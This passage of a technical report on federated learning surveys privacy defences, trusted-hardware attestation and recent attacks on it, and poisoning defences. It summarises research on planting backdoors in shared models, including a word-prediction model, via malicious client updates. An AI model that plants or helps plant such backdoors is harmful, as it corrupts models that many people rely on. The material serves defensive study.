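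Adding too little noise to the gradients gives a false sense of safety. Fowl and colleagues could still see private content in images after adding a modest amount, and *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (2025) presents another reconstruction attack on clients that use local noise. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server or can apply strong enough protection themselves.

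Distributed noise still helps when the server sends clients different models, because honest clients add their noise even if the rest of their update is zero. But the server then knows that anything it can detect in the total comes from its target.

All these defences depend on the client's software, which often comes from the company that runs the server. An app could leave out the masks or the noise. According to Daly and colleagues, the owner of a phone running Gboard's older system could, with substantial effort, check for this by inspecting the installed program. The owner could not check what the server was running.

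Boenisch and colleagues recommend publishing the client's code. This is conclusive only if outsiders can build an identical program from the published code and compare it with the installed one. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) says that Google publishes its client code, but that the apps containing it may be proprietary or impossible to reproduce in this way. Even full verification of the app doesn't show its user whether the other clients are real.

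### Checking the server's program

A trusted execution environment lets clients check the server's software as well. The check is called remote attestation:

1. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of it.
2. The program creates a pair of encryption keys, and the hardware signs a report containing the hash and the public key. The signature can be traced back to the chip's manufacturer.
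3. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program whose code is public.
4. If they match, the client encrypts its data with the public key, so that only that program can decrypt it.

Meta's system for collecting statistics, described in *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), also has the client check the settings with which the program started.

In the Google design that Eichner and colleagues describe, several programs may process the data after the phone has gone offline. The phone therefore checks the attestation of only a key service, the ledger, which then checks the other programs. Each upload is tied to an access policy that lists which programs may use the data, in what order and how often. A policy might allow one program to select certain fields and another to release a noisy sum with ε of at most 1, and let each run only once. The ledger gives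 decryption keys only to programs that the policy allows. It deletes the keys after a set time, which makes the uploads unreadable.

Without the limit on repeated use, an operator could run the same computation many times and average out the noise. Crashes make the limit harder to enforce. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that trains for 1,000 rounds, releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may restart from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier, because it would then release a second version of the round-200 model with different noise.

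Phones accept a ledger program or access policy only if it appears in a public log run by an independent non-profit organisation. If anyone removes an entry from this log, others can detect it. Even people who don't own a participating phone can therefore see every program that might process the data. Google can keep code secret only if it handles one person's data at a time, before the public code adds the noise.

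Google first used the design for statistics, and *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. In Gboard's newer system, training also takes place inside the protected hardware, so the operator no longer sends phones a model to train. The attested program adds all the noise, so the guarantee holds even if every other client is fake. In the example with 99 fake clients, the limit on ε would stay at 2.5.

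Someone still has to read the published code and confirm that it protects privacy. Google signs its own programs and policies. The design lets phones also require an independent auditor's signature, but Google's production system did not use this option when Eichner and colleagues revised their paper in March 2025.

They also exclude physical attacks, flaws in the processor and side channels (indirect clues such as timing or patterns of memory access). They argue that an attacker would need both a hardware failure and a dishonest or compromised operator. This is better than trusting the operator alone, but the operator is also the party best placed to exploit a hardware flaw. A failure could also expose more than in the older design, because phones now upload encrypted training data instead of gradients.

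### Weaknesses in the hardware

Gboard's system runs on AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which are meant to protect a virtual machine (a software-based computer that shares a physical server with others) from whoever controls that server. In 2025 and 2026, researchers disclosed serious weaknesses in both.

Some attacks require physical access to the server. One such attack, TEE.fail, reported in October 2025, uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's technologies (The Hacker News, 2025). In some cases, these included attestation keys from fully updated machines. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine appear protected, and the researchers used this method to undermine Nvidia's protection for AI chips. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

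*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, to the same weakness in memory encryption. The same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted, and fixing this requires new hardware. The paper adds that guarded data centres are harder to attack because someone has to install a device in the machine. Guards offer less protection if the suspected attacker runs the data centre.

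In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a small, cheap device to make a protected machine read old data as if it were new. The attack affects both technologies, and on Intel TDX it also lets an attacker forge attestation reports. The researchers coordinated its disclosure with Intel and AMD.

Other attacks on AMD's technology need only software, so a dishonest administrator, or an intruder with the same level of access, would not have to touch the machine:

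- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors.
- With the attack in XCA's *Mior* (2026), whoever controls the server can read and change a protected machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports.
- *SKYFALL* shows that privileged software can recover data from protected machines. AMD responded by assigning the flaw an identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-40671.

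A genuine attestation report doesn't guarantee that a client's data is going to the right machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. An attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine while the client checks a report from a legitimate one, because the report proves which software is running but not where. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. An IETF working group is adding mathematical checking of the protocol (formal verification) to its standards work.

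Combining protected hardware with secure aggregation reduces the damage if the hardware fails. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to find more side-channel flaws in such hardware, and they describe a Google system that combines the two methods to collect statistics from Android's safety features. Phones encrypt their data so that the server can decrypt only the noisy total, and attestation shows that the server is running the published program. A hardware flaw alone would therefore not expose any one phone's data.

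This added protection currently covers only a limited set of computations, whereas Gboard's training program has to read individual examples inside the hardware. The protection also relies on small committees of phones to help decrypt the total, so a server that could fill a committee with fake phones might get around it.

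## Can faulty or poisoned updates be caught when nobody can see them?

Besides the threat a dishonest server poses to clients' privacy, clients can send updates that harm the model. An attacker may poison it on purpose, and an honest hospital may harm it by accident because of a software bug or wrongly labelled scans.

Many defences look for updates that differ from the rest. If three clients send 5, 7 and 69, a server that can read the updates will notice the 69. With secure aggregation it learns only the total, 81, which it would also get if each client sent 27. Among these defences, Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to the others, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each entry, and FLTrust compares each update's direction with that of a trusted one. *CQSA* (Nath and Kasyap, 2026) points out that all three need readable updates.

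### One client against thousands

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that a single client can plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave on inputs of the attacker's choice and work normally otherwise. For example, an image classifier might label every car with a racing stripe as a bird. Because the server averages the updates, a client that makes its own update large enough can outweigh everyone else. In the paper's tests, one malicious client that took part in one round could make the backdoor work every time. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 clients, an attacker needed to control only eight to make it work half the time, while an attacker who could tamper only with training data needed 400.

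Secure aggregation made the attack easier, because the server could not spot the unusual update or trace it to a client. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues also produced malicious updates that got past several detectors that could inspect each update in full. The server might therefore still have missed the attack without secure aggregation.

### What a length limit can and cannot do

The simplest remedy is to limit the length of each update. Suppose nine of ten clients send (3, 4), which has length 5, and the tenth sends (−300, −400). The average is (−27.3, −36.4), so one client has reversed the direction of training. If the server accepts only updates of length 5 or less, the strongest opposing update the tenth client can send is (−3, −4), and the average becomes (2.4, 3.2). With *K* clients and a limit of *B*, changing one client's update can move the average by at most 2*B*/*K*.

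The server still accepts the update (−3, −4), although it points in exactly the wrong direction. It may come from an attacker, or from a hospital that accidentally swapped the labels for healthy and diseased patients. The limit controls how much each client can influence the result but doesn't show whether the client's data are correct.

In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) tested how much protection this gives when attackers control less than 5% of a round's clients, a share they consider realistic. They trained two small image classifiers with one malicious client among 30 or 40 in a round. Some backdoors affected common images, such as ordinary sevens that the attacker wanted the model to read as ones, and others affected rare images, such as sevens written in the European style.

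Without a limit, the attacker could plant a backdoor in a single round. With a suitable limit, single-round attacks failed, even when Lycklama and colleagues used three methods adapted to the limit. An attacker who took part in every round also failed with common images, as the backdoor worked less than 10% of the time. With rare images, it worked half the time after 75 rounds on one classifier and 500 on the other. Honest clients have few such images, so their updates seldom correct the model.

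The share of malicious clients matters too. On the digit classifier, the backdoor for common images almost never worked when attackers controlled up to 6.6% of the clients in each round, but it worked more than half the time when they controlled 26.7%.

Lycklama and colleagues consider a persistent attacker unlikely among phones, because the server picks clients at random. To take part in round after round, an attacker would have to control more than 1% of all devices, possibly hundreds of thousands. That argument doesn't apply to hospitals, which can take part in every round. One compromised hospital among 40 is in the same position as the persistent attacker in the experiment.

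The evidence is more reassuring for attacks that only make a model worse. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that length limits are enough to protect real cross-device systems. All of this evidence dates from 2023 or earlier and comes mostly from small models, so it gives little guidance on poisoning today's language models.

The limit also has to suit the stage of training, because honest updates usually get shorter over time. A loose limit lets backdoors through, while a tight one forces honest clients to shrink their updates, which slows the model's learning. Lycklama and colleagues therefore have clients report the lengths of their updates and set the limit at 1.5 times the median, which a minority of false reports cannot push arbitrarily high. The server receives each reported length, but they think this affects privacy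 only slightly.

### Proving that a hidden update obeys a rule

Distributed differential privacy already limits the length of updates by clipping them, but each client clips its own update, and a malicious client can skip this step. To enforce the limit, the server needs proof that each update is within it.

The client can send the server a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof. The commitment hides a number but prevents the client from changing it later. The proof shows that a statement about the number is true and reveals nothing else.

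In a toy version, a client commits to 5 by picking a random number, say 4, and computing 2⁵ × 3⁴ modulo 47, which is 7. Another client commits to 7 with the random number 2 and gets 2⁷ × 3², which is 24 modulo 47. The server multiplies the two commitments, 7 and 24, and gets 168, which is 27 modulo 47. This equals 2¹² × 3⁶ modulo 47, so it is a commitment to 12, the sum of the inputs. In RoFL, the random numbers act as masks. The server receives only their sum from the secure aggregation protocol and uses it to uncover the total.

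To prove that a hidden number lies between 0 and 7, the client can commit to the number's three binary digits, prove that each is 0 or 1, and show that they combine to give the number. For 5, the digits are 1, 0 and 1, because 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. RoFL uses a proof system called Bulletproofs, which merges these range checks for all the entries into one short proof.

To prove a limit on length, the client also commits to the square of each entry and proves that the squares add up to less than the square of the limit. It must still prove that each entry is small. Otherwise, in arithmetic modulo 100, a client could use an entry of 10, whose square, 100, counts as 0.

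### RoFL, EIFFeL, ELSA and ACORN

RoFL keeps the usual single server. The proofs are slow to produce, so Lycklama and colleagues also tried checking a random sample of entries, which the server picks only after the client has committed to all of them. If at least 0.5% of the entries exceed the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has at most a one in 100 million chance of missing them all. Sampling works for a limit on each entry, but not for a limit on total length, because one oversized entry could make the sum of squares wrap around. Bell and colleagues object to sampling in a similar system because an attacker can corrupt a model by making large changes to one or a few entries.

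In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the clients check one another's updates, a job that separate servers do in Prio. Each client splits its update and its proof into Shamir shares for the other clients. Some clients may report false shares, but the server can correct for this if enough clients are honest. For example, if four shares should be 13, 16, 19 and 22 and one client reports 25 instead of 19, the other three still fall on a line and the server can ignore the false one.

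EIFFeL can check any rule built from additions and multiplications, as long as the rule's settings are public. One such rule compares an update's direction with that of a gradient the server computes from public data. This could catch the (−3, −4) update in the example, but it requires suitable public data and might also reject an update from an honest hospital with unusual patients.

*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues) uses two servers. The clients supply the random material the servers need for multiplication, and the servers verify it. Each client also sends a fingerprint of the messages the servers should exchange while checking its update, so an honest server can detect cheating by the other. This protection against a malicious server adds 7–25% to the running time. It covers only privacy, so a malicious server can still let bad updates through or falsify the total. *SCIF* (Su, Bangalore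 and colleagues) identifies the same weakness in Prio.

ACORN returns to a single server, and clients send much less data because each can commit to an entire update with one 256-bit value. Of its two versions, ACORN-detect lets the server notice a bad update, but the server must then abandon the round. ACORN-robust lets the server remove the bad update and continue, but clients must exchange more messages, and the privacy proof covers only an honest-but-curious server. Bell and colleagues measured only ACORN-detect.

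All four groups tested an image classifier with about 273,000 parameters:

| System | What it can prove | Who must be trusted | What a bad client can cause | Time per round | Data sent per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Limit on length or on each entry | Enough clients for privacy; the server for the checks | Rejection of its update, or an abandoned round if its masks are wrong | 2,250 s | About 75 MB |
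| EIFFeL | Any rule built from additions and multiplications | More than two-thirds of clients; the server for the checks | Removal of its update | 20.5 s | 132 MB |
| ELSA | Limit on length and on each entry | One of two servers for privacy; both for the checks | Removal of its update | 7.3 s | About 44 MB |
| ACORN-detect | Limit on length or on each entry, or on the number of ones in a list of zeros and ones | Enough clients for privacy; the server for the checks | An abandoned round | 100 s | About 0.5 MB |

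The figures are only roughly comparable because the teams used different machines and numbers of clients. The times for RoFL and ACORN include about 21 seconds of ordinary training, while ELSA's covers aggregation alone. RoFL's time is an extrapolation, and ACORN's covers only the client's work. For EIFFeL, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues first compressed the updates to 10,000 entries, which reduced accuracy by about 7%. EIFFeL's traffic grows with the square of the number of clients. Bell and colleagues estimate that 1,000 clients with uncompressed updates of similar size would each need to send 240 GB.

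The teams also disagree about RoFL. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe its server as honest-but-curious. Lycklama and colleagues say that updates stay private even if the server is malicious, and that only the correctness of the result depends on the server's honesty. Rathee and colleagues think this stronger claim is probably right.

ELSA is the fastest if two independent operators are available. For a single server, ACORN-detect keeps the bandwidth needed for length limits manageable, but one malicious client can keep forcing the server to start again.

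### Inspecting groups instead of clients

The server can also compare the sums of small groups. *CQSA* describes a scheme that randomly divides clients into groups of four or five in each round and applies the usual outlier tests to the groups' totals. The scheme relies on quantum hardware, and Nath and Kasyap have only simulated it, but grouping clients doesn't require such hardware. *SAFELearning* (2021) combines random groups with partial disclosure of the model's parameters, and its tests with 1,000 simulated users showed much better resistance to backdoors.

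Smaller groups make a bad update easier to see but hide honest updates less well. In Elkordy and colleagues' leakage formula, the first term is more than 200 times as large for a group of five as for a cohort of 1,000. If the server rejects a group of five because of one bad client, it also loses four honest updates.

Some defences need only the total of the updates, so they work with ordinary secure aggregation. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues list several, such as applying only the largest entries of the total, or training several models on random subsets of clients and combining their predictions by vote. The server can also test each new model, which will reveal a general loss of accuracy but will probably miss a backdoor unless the test data happen to trigger it.

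### Did the server add correctly?

Clients may also want to check the server's arithmetic, since a dishonest server could skip work or return a false total. This is a separate problem from checking the inputs.

Zhou's two-server protocol adds such a check. The clients share a secret key, a list of numbers as long as an update. Each client multiplies every entry of its update by the matching number in the key and adds up the results to get a short tag. The servers add up the tags without seeing them individually. Clients then compute a tag for the total they receive and compare it with the sum of the tags.

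Suppose the key is (3, 7) and two clients send (5, 2) and (1, 4). Their tags are 15 + 14 = 29 and 3 + 28 = 31, which add up to 60. The correct total is (6, 6), whose tag is also 18 + 42 = 60. If a server reports (7, 6) instead, its tag is 63, not 60, so the clients reject it. A server that knew the key could find a false total with the right tag, such as (13, 3), so the check fails if a client gives the key to a server.

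The tag stays the same size however long the update is. For updates with 20,000 entries, Zhou reports 18 milliseconds of computing per client and 9.5 milliseconds for verification. The protocol also prevents either server from planting a backdoor in the first model, because the clients generate that model by combining random seeds from both servers. Checks like these need scrutiny, because other researchers have broken the security of VOSA, an earlier scheme, and found problems in another, VerSA.

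Zhou assumes that clients follow the protocol, and the tags don't detect poisoning. If a client sends a poisoned update of (−300, −400) with a matching tag, the check confirms only that the servers included it correctly.

### Honest mistakes

Ordinary faults may be harder to catch than crude attacks because they often produce updates of normal size. If one hospital records weight in pounds and the others use kilograms, its update can satisfy a length limit and still harm the model. An outlier test could exclude a site with accurate data but unusual patients, such as a children's hospital, although the model may lack the data that site has. Lycklama and colleagues found a similar problem with rare backdoors, since preventing a model from learning them would also prevent it from learning genuine rare cases.

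The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, and Spain's AEPD discuss data quality in the European Union's TechDispatch. When data stay at separate sites, nobody can compare records across them or assess the training data as a whole, and it can be hard to judge how credible each source is. The two authorities propose several checks but don't sort them by whether they work with secure aggregation. That depends on what each check needs:

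| Proposed check | Does the server need individual updates? |
|---|---|
| Check data extraction and conversion at each site | No |
| Use the same sampling and normalisation methods everywhere | No |
| Monitor the mix of local data and rebalance it before training | No |
| Compare statistics about the sites' data | No, but it needs information about each site's data |
| Measure how far local training moved the model | Only the update's length, which the client can report or prove |
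| Test whether a site's update improves the shared model | Yes |
| Look for statistical outliers among updates | Yes, or at least totals for small groups |
| Test local models and remove poisoned ones | Yes |

Sites can compare data without pooling them by using private set intersection, a form of MPC that finds the records two datasets have in common. Measuring how much the model changed is of limited use, because a large change may indicate good data when all sites have similar data, but some research suggests it indicates poor data when they don't.

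The authorities regard testing models and removing poisoned ones as the most promising defence against poisoning, but ordinary secure aggregation prevents this. Comparing totals with and without one site would not solve the problem, because the difference would reveal that site's update.

One way round this is to test the models inside protected hardware, known as trusted execution environments. In *CrowdGuard* (2022), clients use their own data to test one another's models there, then vote on which ones look poisoned. The hardware keeps the models confidential but cannot guarantee honest votes, so the server also has to filter out false ones.

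## What does the protection cost, and who uses it?

Hiding updates in a sum adds little overhead. In recent tests with models of about 50,000 to 60,000 parameters, a client spent between a hundredth and a quarter of a second per round on masking. The overhead rises steeply when organisations use homomorphic encryption for more than adding, or run a whole neural network under MPC. Published figures need careful reading, because many research groups simulate all the clients on one computer, and some of the extra time they report has little to do with cryptography.

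### How much more data a client sends

The earliest figures come from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, a 2016 forerunner of Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol. With 1,024 clients and updates of about a million 16-bit entries, each client sent 1.73 times as much data as it would have without protection. With 16,384 clients and about 17 million entries, each sent 1.98 times as much.

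Most of the increase comes from the extra bits that keep the total from wrapping around. With 1,024 clients, each 16-bit entry needs 26 bits, so the masked update alone is 1.625 times the size of the original. With 16,384 clients, each entry needs 30 bits, or 1.875 times the original. In both cases, the rest of the increase is keys and secret shares, at about 215 bytes for each other client.

The overhead also depends on the baseline. Machine-learning software often sends each parameter as a 32-bit number, and even the factor of 1.98 brings a 16-bit entry to just under 32 bits, so a client that would otherwise send 32-bit numbers sends no more than before. *SecFD-FL* (2026), which trains a model to forecast demand for electric-vehicle charging, reports no extra traffic per round for this reason. After each pair of clients exchanges a 64-byte secret once, each of the five clients sends 183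 KB per round with or without masks.

### Training on EEG recordings

The most detailed recent measurements come from Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*. They trained a small network, with 60,034 parameters, to sort EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity, into normal and abnormal using the first ten seconds of each recording. The recordings came from a pool of 2,717 in the TUH Abnormal EEG Corpus. One computer with an Intel Core i7-13650HX processor, 24 GB of memory and an Nvidia RTX 5070 graphics card simulated 10, 40 or 70 hospitals for 100 rounds. About four-fifths of the simulated hospitals trained the model and the rest tested it.

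Rajabi and Toorani compared unprotected training with the 2017 protocol and with four versions of the later design in which each client exchanges masks with only a few neighbours. Two versions assume an honest-but-curious server. The other two add signatures and consistency checks against a malicious one, though they still assume that everyone registers their keys honestly. One version of each kind also uses a notary, a separate party that helps clients check the server's total. These are the costs per round with 70 clients:

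| Protection | Computing per client | Computing on the server | Traffic, all clients | Length of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 180 s |
| 2017 protocol | 252 ms | 8.0 s | 21.5 MB | 303 s |
| Neighbours, honest-but-curious server | 19 ms | 0.40 s | 17.7 MB | 279 s |
| Neighbours, malicious server | 36 ms | 0.23 s | 20.0 MB | 282 s |
| Neighbours, honest-but-curious server, notary | 43 ms | 0.41 s | 34.8 MB | 284 s |
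| Neighbours, malicious server, notary | 59 ms | 0.24 s | 37.2 MB | 285 s |

The server times for the malicious-server versions look too low, which Rajabi and Toorani attribute to the way the software logged them. The whole aggregation stage took 0.76 seconds with the extra checks and 0.49 seconds without them.

Using neighbours saves a lot with 70 clients but little with ten, where the server needed 25 milliseconds per round instead of 54. It also weakens the protection against collusion. With 70 clients, each client has 11 neighbours, and any six of them can restore its secrets, whereas the 2017 protocol, as set up here, requires 36 clients to do so. A group of ten hospitals could therefore reasonably choose the 2017 protocol.

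Sending 70 unprotected updates of 60,034 32-bit numbers would take 16.8 MB of traffic. The protected version that sends the least data adds about 5% to that, and the 2017 protocol adds 28%. Using the notary roughly doubles the traffic, mostly because every client has to receive the total in order to check it. That check is limited because the server tells the notary which clients took part, so the server can leave a client out of both the list and the total without anyone noticing.

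Protected rounds took about 55% longer than unprotected ones at all three cohort sizes, but masking accounts for very little of the increase. With 70 clients, the version with the least overhead added 99 seconds to a round, and only half a second of that came from the aggregation stage. Even local training took longer, at 3.4 seconds instead of 2.3, although masks don't change how a client trains. The simulation software probably handles the extra message steps slowly, so the 55% is a poor guide to the delay real hospitals would see. The half-second is also a poor guide, because hospitals would have to wait for messages to cross a network.

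The study cannot show whether protection reduces accuracy, because Rajabi and Toorani did not keep the accuracy figures for unprotected training. In the least demanding version, accuracy averaged over all 100 rounds was 79% with ten clients, 70% with 40 and 59% with 70. About half the recordings are abnormal, so guessing would score around 50%. The decline doesn't show that adding clients reduces accuracy, because the ten-client runs had 2,000 training recordings and the others had only about 1,000, split into smaller portions. The data were also split differently between protocols, which may explain why accuracy with 40 clients was 78% with the notary and 70% without it, even though the notary never alters an update.

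The running times have other limits. The 70-client figures come from a single run. No client dropped out, so the times exclude the recovery of missing clients' masks, which can be the server's heaviest task. No server or client cheated either.

*SecFD-FL* also reports a low figure for clients. Generating masks for 46,860 parameters took each client 10.4 milliseconds on a standard processor, less than 0.1% of training time. In the EEG study, a client in a group of ten needed about 9 milliseconds for masks, keys and secret shares.

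### A hundred thousand phones

Mehmood and colleagues timed their DisAgg protocol against One-shot Private Aggregation (OPA), with 100,000 clients and updates of 100,000 entries. They ran the computations on an Intel Xeon Gold 5220 server with 128 GB of memory and estimated transfer times from typical 5G speeds.

| Stage of one round | OPA | DisAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 51.0 s | 14.0 s |
| Data transfer, ordinary client | 6.9 s | 13.6 s |
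| Data transfer, committee member | 1.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Computing, ordinary client | 27.8 s | 6.2 s |
| Computing, committee member | 0.2 s | 18.8 s |
| Computing, server | 211.2 s | 8.9 s |
| Total | 298.3 s | 65.3 s |

Most of DisAgg's advantage comes from the server's computing time, which an operator could cut by buying more machines. Without it, the totals are 87 and 56 seconds. An ordinary phone still does much less computing with DisAgg, while the phones on the committee do much more.

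Phone owners picked for the committee may also have to download a lot of data. For a million clients and a million entries, Mehmood and colleagues calculate that the fastest DisAgg configuration would send each committee member more than 12 GB per round, compared with about 32 MB for OPA. A larger committee would reduce this to 269 MB, and DisAgg would still be three times as fast as OPA.

Slow connections can cancel DisAgg's speed advantage over OPA. In a test with 100 clients, a tenth of them on 3G, DisAgg was slower if the server waited for everyone. Leaving out the slowest tenth made DisAgg faster but lowered accuracy by about 1.5% after 30 rounds. It also means the model is trained on less data from people with poor connections, a bias that Ma and colleagues wanted to reduce with Flamingo.

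Mehmood and colleagues trained five models with 44,000 to 297,000 trainable parameters. The cryptography itself did not lower accuracy, because both protocols recover the same sum as unprotected training.

### Where the 1,200% comes from

Zorz (October 2026) reported in *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* that encryption can increase the computing needed to train a model on heart data by up to 1,200%, to 13 times the original amount. The figure comes from Yüksel's *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (2026), which summarises a doctoral project at Istanbul Technical University.

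The technique responsible is CKKS, a form of homomorphic encryption that works on decimals. Yüksel divided 21,799 heart recordings from 18,869 patients among simulated hospitals in four ways:

| How the data are divided | Added by encryption | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients, same measurements | 30% | 97.8% |
| Same patients, different measurements | 456% | 99.9% |
| Different patients, plus one site with heart-signal data on all of them | 58% | 98.2% |
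| A similar mix, in which that kind of site also acts as the server and holds the diagnoses | 1,200% | 97.1% |

Only the first arrangement resembles ordinary secure aggregation, in which each hospital trains a complete model and the server adds up the updates. When sites hold different measurements of the same patients, no site can run the whole model alone, so the system must encrypt intermediate results as well as updates. This probably explains much of the increase from 30% to 456%. The 1,200% figure is a poor estimate for hospitals that only want to add up updates.

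The paper gives neither the hardware nor the size of the model, so readers can't convert its percentages into seconds. The accuracy figures don't isolate the effect of encryption either, because one encrypted arrangement scored higher than a model trained on pooled data, which reached 98.5%. Zorz adds that real hospitals have messier data and networks, which tend to increase the overhead.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (Sharma, Pajula and colleagues, 2026) tested CKKS over the public internet. The models predicted whether a person would have a heart attack or heart failure within four years, using Swedish register data on 660,427 people. Each of the four sites held one county's records. Two sites ran on small cloud machines with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory. The other two shared a 32-thread server with the system that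 added up the updates.

Training a network with only 66 parameters for 250 rounds took 10.5 hours without protection and 17.7 hours with encryption, an increase of 69%. But encrypting and decrypting an update took 0.02 seconds in total, or about five seconds over the whole run. A version that added noise instead of encrypting took 17.4 hours, so something other than cryptography must account for most of the extra seven hours. With an 11-parameter model, the encrypted run finished slightly sooner than the unprotected one. Distributing the training slowed it far more than encrypting it did, since the same network took seven seconds to train on pooled data.

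Encryption greatly increased the traffic. An encrypted update from the 66-parameter network was 5.4 MB, about 20,000 times the size of the unencrypted numbers. The factor should be much smaller for larger models, because one CKKS ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers.

Noise reduced accuracy, but encryption did not. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a person who later fell ill above one who did not. It was 0.680 for the unprotected network, 0.686 with encryption and 0.657 with noise. The share of future patients that the network identified fell more sharply with noise, from 18% to 8%. With the 11-parameter model it fell from 20% to 2%, even though Sharma and colleagues had set ε for that model at 10,000, which gives no meaningful guarantee. Encryption can't replace the noise because the two methods protect against different things.

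### Running a whole model

Using MPC to run a large model takes far longer than using it to add up updates. Das and colleagues projected that a 70-billion-parameter model would take minutes to hours per token, and a chatbot's answer can contain hundreds of tokens. In the EEG study, the server and clients all ran on a single computer and completed a protected sum of 70 updates in half a second. The workloads are too different for an exact ratio, but a company that can easily run secure aggregation may still be unable to offer private answers from a large language model.

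Medical monitoring shows a similar divide. Yüksel also built a system that computes statistics on encrypted heart signals. Its averages agreed 99.17% with those from unencrypted signals, and its minimum values agreed 93.75%. The tests on encrypted data covered only such statistics, not the diagnostic neural network.

### Who uses these methods

Google has used secure aggregation at the largest documented scale, to keep its own servers from reading individual phones' updates. But its Gboard keyboard, the most prominent example of federated learning on phones, has given up the design that secure aggregation was made for and now relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs).

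Speed may be one attraction of protected hardware. *DIST-FL* (2026) compares a TEE-based system for adding up updates with an MPC baseline over long-distance connections. The MPC baseline was much slower, and its performance depended strongly on model size, while the TEE-based system stayed fairly stable. But protected hardware also has the weaknesses that researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026.

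Secure aggregation is still used to collect statistics from phones, which involves much shorter vectors than model training. Google's system for Android's safety features uses it, with a TEE as a second layer, while Meta's PAPAYA system relies on TEEs. DAP, the two-server alternative for browsers and apps, is still a draft.

Most of the examples among organisations are trials. The Swedish system is one of the better documented, and Sharma and colleagues describe it as a technical validation outside clinical care. It encrypts updates so that the server cannot read them, and the sites decrypt the total with a private key. The server and one dishonest site could therefore work together to expose another site's update. Two of the four sites also ran on the server's own machine, which left less separation than four independent hospitals would have. A national agency already held all the records,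 and the researchers divided them by county for the test.

Another project, LICORICE, is at a similar stage. According to the magazine ERCIM News, it combines secure federated learning, MPC and private neural-network inference into a set of tools, with one pilot in healthcare and one in cybersecurity.

Police forces may be the next group of users. *How emerging privacy technologies could reshape law enforcement* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, announced an assessment that the centre carried out with Europol, the EU's police agency. The assessment covers the opportunities and challenges that AI, encrypted computing and similar technologies present for law enforcement.

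## Are masked updates and secret shares still personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data, which means information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a masked update or a secret share is personal data, whoever processes it has duties under the GDPR, even if they can't read it. The same update or share can be personal data for one party that holds it but not for another.

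Most of the duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, has fewer. Hospitals that train a model together would normally be controllers, and a company they hire to run the server would be a processor.

### What makes someone identifiable

The most recent official account of the test is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities. The EDPB accepted comments until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

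Data are personal if they relate to a person and someone can identify that person. Identifying people means telling them apart from others, so that it becomes possible to treat them differently, and it doesn't require a name. In one of the EDPB's examples, "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" identifies someone if only one person on the street fits the description.

The test counts only methods that someone is reasonably likely to use. For data to be anonymous, the chance of identification needn't be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice, because identification is impossible, illegal or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. The EDPB also counts outside help, so if a company can't identify people itself but could easily hire someone who can, the data are still personal for that company.

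### The SRB judgment

The leading case, EDPS v SRB, began with the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. As William Fry's *The Art Of Staying Anonymous Confirmed* (2025) explains, the SRB replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which could not link the codes to names. Some shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB hadn't told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) upheld the complaint, but the EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023.

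On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's ruling and sent the case back. Its press release, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), lists three findings:

- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.
- Coded data are not personal data in all cases and for everyone. If the coding really prevents a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
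- The duty to inform people depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. The SRB therefore had to tell people about Deloitte, whether or not the comments were personal data in Deloitte's hands.

The case concerned the data-protection rules for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies its reasoning to the GDPR.

### Applying the judgment to a single share

In the earlier two-server example, server A holds 68 and server B holds 37, and neither number alone reveals client 1's input. By the Court's reasoning, 68 may not be personal data for server A's operator if the operator isn't reasonably likely to obtain 37. This is an inference, because the Court was considering coded comments, not secret shares.

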